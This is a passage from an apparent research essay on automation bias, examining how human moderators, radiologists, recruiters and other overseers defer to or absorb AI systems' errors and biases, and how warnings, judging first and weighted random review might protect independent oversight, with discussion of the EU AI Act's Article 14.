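The best-known evidence of such a skew comes from 2019, when Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of posts that people had labelled for hate speech. They found that typical features of African American English correlated with labels such as "offensive", and that models trained on the collections picked up the pattern. Tweets in the dialect, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on the language and culture of automated moderation.

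Sap and colleagues also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in. These annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Part of the skew therefore came from how people read tweets when labelling them, and telling them the likely dialect could reduce it.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes two further studies that point to the training data as a source of bias. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for standard American English. In 2022, Sap and another group of colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

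These studies explain how skewed labels produce skewed flags, but their figures describe older datasets and models, not the systems that platforms use in 2026. Platforms' figures are more recent but less specific. Meta's 2025 report lists, by EU language, the share of automated actions on Facebook posts that the company later reversed. The rate was 5.9% for Slovenian, 10.7% for English, 18.5% for German, 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese.

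These gaps could come from differences in accuracy, in what people post, or in how readily they appeal. The figures combine all varieties of English, so they might not reveal a classifier that treats one dialect much worse than another.

Meta gives its moderators some of the help that worked for Sap's annotators. It sometimes provides background on words that can be slurs or a form of self-empowerment, depending on who uses them. Some moderators can also use a tool that highlights slurs. The background should make harmless uses easier to recognise, but the highlighting may draw attention to the same words that misled the classifier.

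### How people check a machine's labels

The largest experiment covered here on checking AI suggestions used company reports instead of social media posts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table had a figure above it that an AI had supposedly extracted from the table, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and deliberately included errors.

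The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others. Only the remaining seven counted, and four of those were wrong. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and half were offered a chance at a bonus for accuracy.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. People who had just seen three errors in a row were no better at catching the next ones. Having to type in a correction made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement, 68% against 66%, but not after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

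Moderation involves the same kind of extra work. Reviewers at Meta who find that a post breaks the rules must also record which policy it violates. If they respond as the participants did, this step would make them slightly more inclined to leave a post up.

Who did the checking mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical ones caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. People aged 35 or over and people who took longer also missed fewer errors, after adjustment for other factors. But the link with scepticism is a correlation, so making a trusting moderator more sceptical might not have the same effect.

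Participants caught 82% of errors such as a swapped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission. Moderation is probably most like catching this last kind of error, because moderators have to apply written rules to unclear cases.

All the participants saw the AI's figures, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made alone. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did include a group without AI. They recruited 410 online workers, most of whom labelled quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people read each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

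Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the LLM GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, they chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. "Basing decisions on data" went from being the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated, with 4 quotations, to being tied for second, with 19.

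The workers who saw suggestions were not just clicking through, since they took at least as long as the group without suggestions and failed simple comprehension questions about as often. They also felt more confident. Schroeder and colleagues caution that online workers may be easier to influence than specialists. The labels were a matter of interpretation, so moving towards GPT-4's answers did not necessarily make people less accurate.

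Two smaller studies give conflicting evidence on whether people become less critical over time. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), two annotators questioned an LLM's labels at first but grew more comfortable with them, though they still wanted to refine the labels by hand. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions, which the researchers took as a sign that the students were not very susceptible to its errors.

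### What is known about working moderators

None of these studies tested the same people again after removing the machine's labels. Each worker in Schroeder's experiment was in only one group, so the result shows deference to the labels but not whether it carries over once they are gone. No published study appears to have tested whether working moderators keep a classifier's pattern when they judge posts it has not selected.

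Researchers do study moderators for other reasons. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for an international contractor, and in a second study compared moderators with technology support workers. It looked for post-traumatic stress, depression, physical symptoms and substance use. Those conditions could affect how moderators judge posts, but measuring them doesn't show whether moderators have become harsher on some groups.

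*Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024), a thesis, warns that moderators who repeatedly read false information may come to believe it, a phenomenon called the illusory truth effect. This would differ from carry-over, in which moderators absorb the classifier's pattern, because the false belief would come from the posts, even if a classifier had helped to put them in the queue. Moderators who came to believe a false claim about vaccines would also tend to leave it up, whereas those who absorbed the classifier's pattern would tend to remove what it flags.

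A study that only compared moderators before and after they started the job could not separate the two effects. Researchers would need to compare moderators who read similar material but whose classifiers made different mistakes.

### When decisions become training data

A moderator's decision about one post can also become training data for automated systems. Meta uses every decision by its reviewers to train its technology, and YouTube supplies most of its systems with millions of data points from human reviews. TikTok's *Content moderation* describes the same practice.

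Training a skewed classifier on these decisions can correct it if moderators judge independently. Each time they clear a harmless post in the dialect from the earlier example, they add training data that should lower the scores of similar posts. If they follow the flag instead, the next version is trained on the classifier's mistake as if it were a human judgment. This loop resembles the one in policing, where software is trained on the results of patrols it directs. Harmless posts that the classifier removes automatically may add no correction at all, because nobody has reviewed them.

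Agreement between moderators and the classifier then becomes a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose the classifier is right about 70% of posts, a moderator working alone is right about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62% of posts: 56% where both are right and 6% where both are wrong. Now suppose the moderator copies the classifier's answer on half the posts. Agreement rises to 81%, while the moderator's accuracy falls to 75%. A company that tested the classifier against this moderator's decisions would conclude that it was right 81% of the time.

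Schroeder and colleagues measured this kind of inflation by scoring GPT-4 against people's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of correct labels found. The same GPT-4 answers averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they have all seen the same suggestions. Schroeder's five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, but 38% when the screen had already highlighted them. Beck and colleagues warn that studies which treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality may overestimate quality for this reason. Hiding the machine's answer would stop reviewers from deferring to it, but their judgments still wouldn't be independent if they had already absorbed the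 machine's pattern.

Appeals provide only a partial check on moderation decisions, since they miss the people who never complain. Over two years, platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the decisions challenged in 165 million internal appeals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). But a low reversal rate is hard to interpret. Facebook's 12 restorations per 100 complaints about hateful-conduct removals could mean that most of the removals were right, or that whoever handled the complaints shared the view behind the original decisions.

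Before launching a new tool, Meta also records what the tool would have done and has people assess the results. It regularly audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers, and it compares new AI systems with its most experienced reviewers. Random samples avoid the queue's selection bias, but all these checks depend on people whose judgment the existing system might have shaped, and the most experienced reviewers may have worked with that system longest.

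Even Meta's estimate of how much content breaks its rules depends on how reviewers label a sample. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The company is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI was trained on the same reviewers' decisions as the classifiers, both could make the same mistakes, which would not show up in either the removals or the prevalence figures.

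## What happens to the quality of human oversight

Reviewers who share a classifier's mistakes catch few of them when they check its output. Human oversight depends on people making different mistakes from the machine, so that they can recognize most of its errors. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still be useful if their errors are in different cases.

### The chance that both are wrong

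The share of cases in which an error gets past both the machine and the human is

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(human wrong | machine wrong),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The last term is not the human's overall error rate. It is their error rate on the cases that the machine gets wrong, and exposure to the machine can raise it while leaving the rest of their work as good as before.

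In Vicente and Matute's third tissue experiment, people's error rate was 7% before they worked with the AI and 33% afterward. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases, and the people checking it misjudge those cases at the same two rates. The number of machine errors they miss would rise from 7 to 33 in every 1,000 cases. This calculation only illustrates the scale of the problem, because the experimental task was easy and artificial.

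Overseers can also overturn outputs that were right, so the full error rate has a second part:

P(final decision wrong) = P(both wrong) + P(machine right) × P(human wrong | machine right).

Accepting every output from this machine would leave 10% of decisions wrong. An overseer who misses a third of its errors would still do better than that, unless they also overturned more than about 7% of its correct outputs. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should compare any method of oversight with simply deferring to the model, since a method that does no better adds nothing.

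Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model answered questions better than either did alone. Much of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve. Carry-over would also weaken it by replacing some of what people knew with the model's mistakes. In one of their own experiments, people checked a model's answers by researching them online and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

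### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

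| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would misrate about 15 of the last 40 mammograms, and a very experienced one between 11 and 12. Someone who copied every AI suggestion would misrate 12. The most experienced group caught almost half of the AI's errors but also rejected some correct suggestions, so even they did barely better than if they had copied every suggestion.

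The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the same 12 they would have misrated without one. Sánchez adds that the AI was not real, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but its figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

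In a smaller study of brain scans, false AI alerts swayed less experienced readers but had no measured effect on the most experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 cases with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. In those cases, inexperienced readers called 63% of scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

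Flawed oversight can also be part of a system that works well. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced reading work by 44%. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups. The benefits of an accurate AI can outweigh the harm from radiologists sometimes following its mistakes. But the trial measured the combined results of radiologists and AI, so it provides little evidence of how well those radiologists would catch a new type of error.

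### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people screen job candidates with AI recommendations, using 528 online participants and 1,526 screening decisions. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Choosing three qualified candidates therefore meant taking two from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased AIs in random order. The researchers based the moderate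 bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs.

The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs.

| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
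| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People matched the moderately biased AI almost exactly. They went against the severely biased one in only about one decision in ten, and slightly more often for low-status jobs. Kyra Wilson, the lead researcher, said that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious".

A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no AI. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed decisions by only 4% on average when it matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them.

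Each participant saw the moderately biased AI only once, so they had little chance of spotting its bias. A single shortlist with two white candidates is no evidence of discrimination. The pattern appears only across many shortlists, and an overseer who approves them one at a time may never see it. The four good candidates were also equally qualified, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. People might resist more if the AI passed over a clearly better candidate.

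*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people adopt a model's biases "as their own". The experiment shows strong deference to the AI, but participants always made their decisions without AI first, so it can't show whether the AI's bias carried over into later decisions made without it.

Professionals followed AI advice much less in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire for an arithmetic task or to lend money to. They earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid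 more money. Some participants worked alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. But the generic AI's biased advice still affected their choices. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

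The researchers had told the professionals that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The warning and the professionals' general reluctance to follow the AI were not enough to keep its bias out of their decisions. Low compliance also does not prove that people are judging independently, since a small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of decisions, adds up to discrimination.

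### Why override and agreement rates mislead

An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers are doing their job can easily count how often they override the machine. The table uses 1,000 invented yes-or-no decisions to show why that count is hard to interpret.

| Overseer | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Total overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
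| Independent | 100 | 93 | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Has absorbed part of the machine's pattern | 100 | 67 | 7 | 74 | 40 |
| Independent, with a better machine | 72 | 67 | 7 | 74 | 12 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 180 |

When the first overseer absorbs part of the machine's pattern, overrides fall from 100 to 74 and agreement with the machine rises from 90% to 92.6%. A manager could conclude that the machine has improved, because an improved machine would produce the same figures. But 40 errors remain when the overseer has absorbed the pattern, compared with only 12 when the machine has improved. A high override rate is no more reassuring, since the overseer who overrides at random does so as often as the independent one and leaves more errors than the machine made.

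To tell these overseers apart, somebody has to find out which decisions were right without relying on the machine or on people who have learned from it. Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians disagree with AI, but says the idea still needs testing. A sudden change in that rate might be a useful prompt to investigate, but the rate cannot show which decisions were right.

Overseers often can't judge a machine's overall performance. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't see how a model performs across a population. Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

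### A workforce trained by the system it replaces

If an organisation withdraws a system because of its bias, the people who oversaw it usually take over its decisions. They may be the only staff available, but they are a poor fallback if they have absorbed the errors that led to the withdrawal. In the earlier example, for every 1,000 cases in the caseload, the machine would make 100 of these errors, staff who had used it would make 33, and staff who had never used it would make 7. The drop from 100 to 33 is a large improvement, but the organisation may consider the problem solved and stop looking for the remaining errors.

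The same staff's answers are also a poor benchmark for choosing a replacement system. Suppose the organisation tests systems on 1,000 old yes-or-no cases and treats its staff's answers as correct. The old system is right on 900 cases and a new one on all 1,000. For simplicity, assume the staff err only on the 100 cases the old system got wrong.

| Staff used as the benchmark | Old machine's score | New machine's score | Measured improvement |
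|---|---|---|---|
| Never used the old machine (7 errors) | 90.7% | 99.3% | 8.6 points |
| Absorbed part of its pattern (33 errors) | 93.3% | 96.7% | 3.4 points |

The new machine is 10 points better than the old one, but about two-thirds of that improvement is missed when it is judged by staff who have picked up the old machine's errors, because they count some of its correct answers as mistakes. If the new machine also made a few errors of its own elsewhere, the organisation could conclude that it was no better than the old one. Training the new machine on these staff's decisions would teach it the old errors, as can happen with moderators' decisions.

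### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the providers who develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system's output.

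These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The National Law Review reports that the rules for AI in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, originally due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

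In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names. They find the Act's duty narrow because providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but nobody is required to prevent it. The duty also falls on providers, although workload, incentives and other conditions at the organisation using the system contribute to the bias. Enforcement would be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a machine often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

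The wording of Article 14 fits deference much better than carry-over, because it concerns reliance on a system's output, and with carry-over there may be no output to rely on. The power to override helps overseers who disagree with the machine, but those who have absorbed its pattern will see nothing to override. Stopping the system also helps less if the people who take over repeat its mistakes. Legislators did discuss something close to deskilling while drafting the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion which warned that relying on AI could make people miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills, but the final recitals don't repeat the warning.

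A regulator could read the law more broadly. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to aim to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, and a check by people who share the machine's bias arguably meets neither requirement. Another article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, which might exclude someone who has learned to make the same errors as the machine. But nothing in Article 14 expressly requires a provider or an employer to test how overseers judge cases when the system is off.

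For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. A second person helps less if both have worked with the system. At the earlier error rates, and if the two people's errors are otherwise unrelated, two reviewers who had never used the machine would both miss an error in about 0.05% of cases, compared with 1.1% for two who had. Prior use of the machine therefore multiplies missed errors by about 5 with one reviewer and by about 22 with two. If both reviewers had learned to make the same mistake on the same cases, the second would catch nothing that the first had missed.

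It is also uncertain how much awareness helps. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study knew the generic AI was biased, but it still influenced them. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. However, warnings did reduce carry-over in the tissue task.

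*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by the researchers who ran the hiring experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately recognise the AI's bias in their own decisions.

### Overseers who overcorrect

Overseers can also trust a machine too little, and a law that warns them only about relying on it could make this worse. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals they studied showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Most would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either AI. Those who received AI advice earned no more than those who worked without it. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, summarised the finding as overseers largely ignoring the AI.

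The professionals also favoured applicants of their own nationality, with Germans preferring Germans and Italians preferring Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues say that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit these preferences, but in their results, personal preferences affected choices about equally whether people had advice from the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The fair AI's advice did not make people more prejudiced or stop them from acting on their existing prejudices.

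Doctors may also fail to use good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they did not test this.

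Even slight overcorrection can cancel the benefit of better vigilance, because a good machine is right much more often than it is wrong. In the example where the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, suppose that training brings the share of its errors that an overseer misses from 33% back to 7%. That prevents wrong decisions in 2.6% of all cases. If the training also makes the overseer wrongly overturn another 3% of the machine's correct outputs, it adds errors in 2.7% of all cases and leaves the organisation slightly worse off. The balance would be different if the machine's errors did more harm than the overseer's, for example by falling repeatedly on the same group.

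The risk of overcorrection is a good reason not to simply tell overseers to distrust the machine, but carry-over is no less of a concern. People can reject much of a machine's advice and still absorb the pattern in it, as some of Glickman and Sharot's participants did.

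## Ways to protect independent judgment and measure its loss

The easiest way to keep operators from adopting a machine's errors is to warn them that it makes mistakes. In the one experiment that allows an estimate, a warning reduced the carry-over of the machine's errors into people's judgments by about half.

### Warnings

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with the tissue-sorting task, in which a simulated AI always mislabels one type of sample. In Experiment 1, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 also had a group that read the warning but never used the AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the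 type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| 2 | No warning | 24–35% | 24–31% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
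| 3 | General warning, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The ranges for Experiment 2 cover two versions of the task, in which the AI's mistake was either a false alarm or a miss.

In Experiment 1, the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off, despite the gap between 7% and 19%. They judged evenly balanced samples the AI's way at similar rates, between 45% and 54%. The "20% wrong" notice had a clear effect only in the second half of the AI phase, when people without any notice followed the AI more and more. In Experiment 2, warned participants made significantly fewer errors over the whole session, but the warning again had no clear effect on how they judged balanced samples.

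The warning in Experiment 3 did little to stop people from following the AI while they were using it. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced carry-over, because afterwards the unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never used the AI and the warned participants did not. This argument is weak, since the warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly from each other. The warned group's 15% is halfway between the 6% for people who had never used the AI and the 24% for the unwarned group.

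The three experiments are more convincing together. Their average, weighted toward the more precise results, is a reduction of about 12 percentage points, give or take 5, in errors after removal. But warned participants in Experiment 3 still made the AI's mistake two and a half times as often as people who had never used the AI.

Knowing how often an AI errs does not seem to be enough to keep people from making the same mistakes. In Experiment 1, the students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, yet they made its mistake most often. The notice about accuracy may have helped more by giving people a reason to check than by telling them a number.

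A warning can also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people trusted a fair model less after a warning about bias. In their own Experiment 1, warned students did as well as the others on samples that the AI judged correctly, but they could easily check those samples themselves. Vicente and Matute's participants also read the warning just once, minutes before the task. Operators who see the same message every day may stop reading it, as many clinicians do with drug warnings.

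### Judging before seeing the alert

Another option is to hide the machine's answer until operators have recorded their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66% gave the rating that the evidence supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's answer first.

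The advantage of judging first mostly disappeared once people saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change their own rating. Only 43% of them then gave the correct rating, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 10 accepted the AI's wrong answer and 32 chose "medium", so the advice mainly made people unsure of what they had seen.

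A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it. But when they responded to the AI's advice, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

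Judging first therefore produces a better first judgment but not necessarily a better final decision. An organisation that uses this method should record the first judgment and not let the same person simply overwrite it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should provide a second opinion and that another person or a committee should examine any disagreement. This takes more staff time and misses cases where the operator and the AI make the same mistake.

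Professionals also revise their first judgments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, experts who had already made their own assessment moved on average about halfway towards the AI's, and they relied on the AI more under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant experiment on assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It tested three methods of interrupting automatic acceptance of AI advice, and none reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations. Judging first is a method of the same kind.

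The method has drawbacks even when it works. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists extra time and lower trust in the AI. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, earlier research found that people may accept recommendations less often after making an initial decision. This can help them avoid the AI's mistakes, but it can also lead them to reject correct recommendations.

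Judging a case before seeing its alert gives little protection against carry-over. The alert can't influence that first judgment, but operators can still learn the machine's pattern from earlier cases, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did.

Practising without the AI beforehand did not prevent people from deferring to it in Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments. But nobody tested those participants again after the AI was turned off, so practice might still help people recover their independent judgment.

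For many alerts, the machine's answer is difficult to hide because operators receive only the cases it has flagged, so they already know its answer when they open one. To hide it, the organisation would have to mix in unflagged cases.

### Describing a risk without recommending an action

Changing how a biased AI words its advice can make people defer to it less. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they had to choose between sending medical help and, if they thought the man might become violent, sending the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

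Some participants had no AI, some saw an AI recommendation to call either the police or medical help, and some saw only a flag when the AI detected a risk of violence. A biased version of the AI indicated a risk of violence much more often for Black and Muslim men. The table shows the odds that participants called the police for these men relative to the comparison group, so 1 means equal treatment.

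| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black and white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men and men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black and white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men and men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the differences under biased recommendations were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. For clinicians who saw biased flags, the 95% confidence interval for the comparison by race is 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 estimated under biased recommendations.

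Flags did less damage than recommendations because people paid less attention to them, but this also made good advice less effective. When an unbiased AI recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.74 times as high as when it did not. With an unbiased flag, the odds were only 1.57 times as high, and the flag had no significant effect on non-experts. Adam and colleagues did not test people again without the AI after they had used it, so nobody knows whether flags also cause less carry-over. Many alerting systems already show only flags and would gain nothing from replacing recommendations with them.

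Less directive advice did not help in a later experiment with doctors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Depending on their group, the doctors saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each also decided one case without advice. A panel of sepsis experts had already rated the possible treatments.

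Doctors chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid and 47.1% without advice. None of the formats differed significantly from no advice, but the single recommendation did significantly better than the options to avoid. Always following the single recommendation would have given an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Doctors often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a slightly different amount of fluid or of drugs that raise blood pressure. Those who saw options to avoid tended not to choose good treatments that the AI had wrongly listed.

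Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider the case. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* found that a conflicting recommendation often made people question their first decision, which information alone may not have done. A recommendation may be most useful to experts who can check it against the details of a case. It is riskier when the machine's errors vary with race or religion, because a single case will not reveal that pattern.

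### Random review of unflagged cases

None of these remedies shows what the AI misses, so someone also has to check a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* about AI systems that grade the output of other medical AI. Examining only uncertain or disputed cases is not enough, because such a system cannot flag a failure it does not recognise. They also recommend checking a random sample of cases on which the graders agree, since both may have made the same error.

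The results need weighting if some cases are more likely to be reviewed than others. For example, an organisation might review every flagged case and a random 10% of the others. In group A of the first section's table, which has 1,000 cases, it would review 78 flagged cases and find 40 problems. It would also review about 92 of the 922 unflagged cases and find, on average, one of their 10 problems. A simple count would give 41 problems in 170 reviewed cases, or 24%, although the true rate is 5%.

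The solution is to divide each problem by the probability that its case would get a review:

estimated problems = sum of 1/*π* over all reviewed cases that have a problem,

where *π* (pi) is the probability of review. A problem in a flagged case counts once, and a problem in an unflagged case counts ten times because nine similar cases went unchecked. The estimate for group A is 40 + 10 = 50 problems, which is correct. For group B it is also 50, so the weighted count shows that the groups have the same base rate. The method fails for cases with no chance of review, such as crimes in a district that nobody samples.

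Small samples make the estimate unreliable. With 10 missed problems and a 10% chance of reviewing each, there is a 35% chance of finding none, which would give an estimate of 40 problems when the true total is 50. The standard error is about 9.5 problems, or 19% of the total. With ten times as many cases, the standard error would be about 6% of the total.

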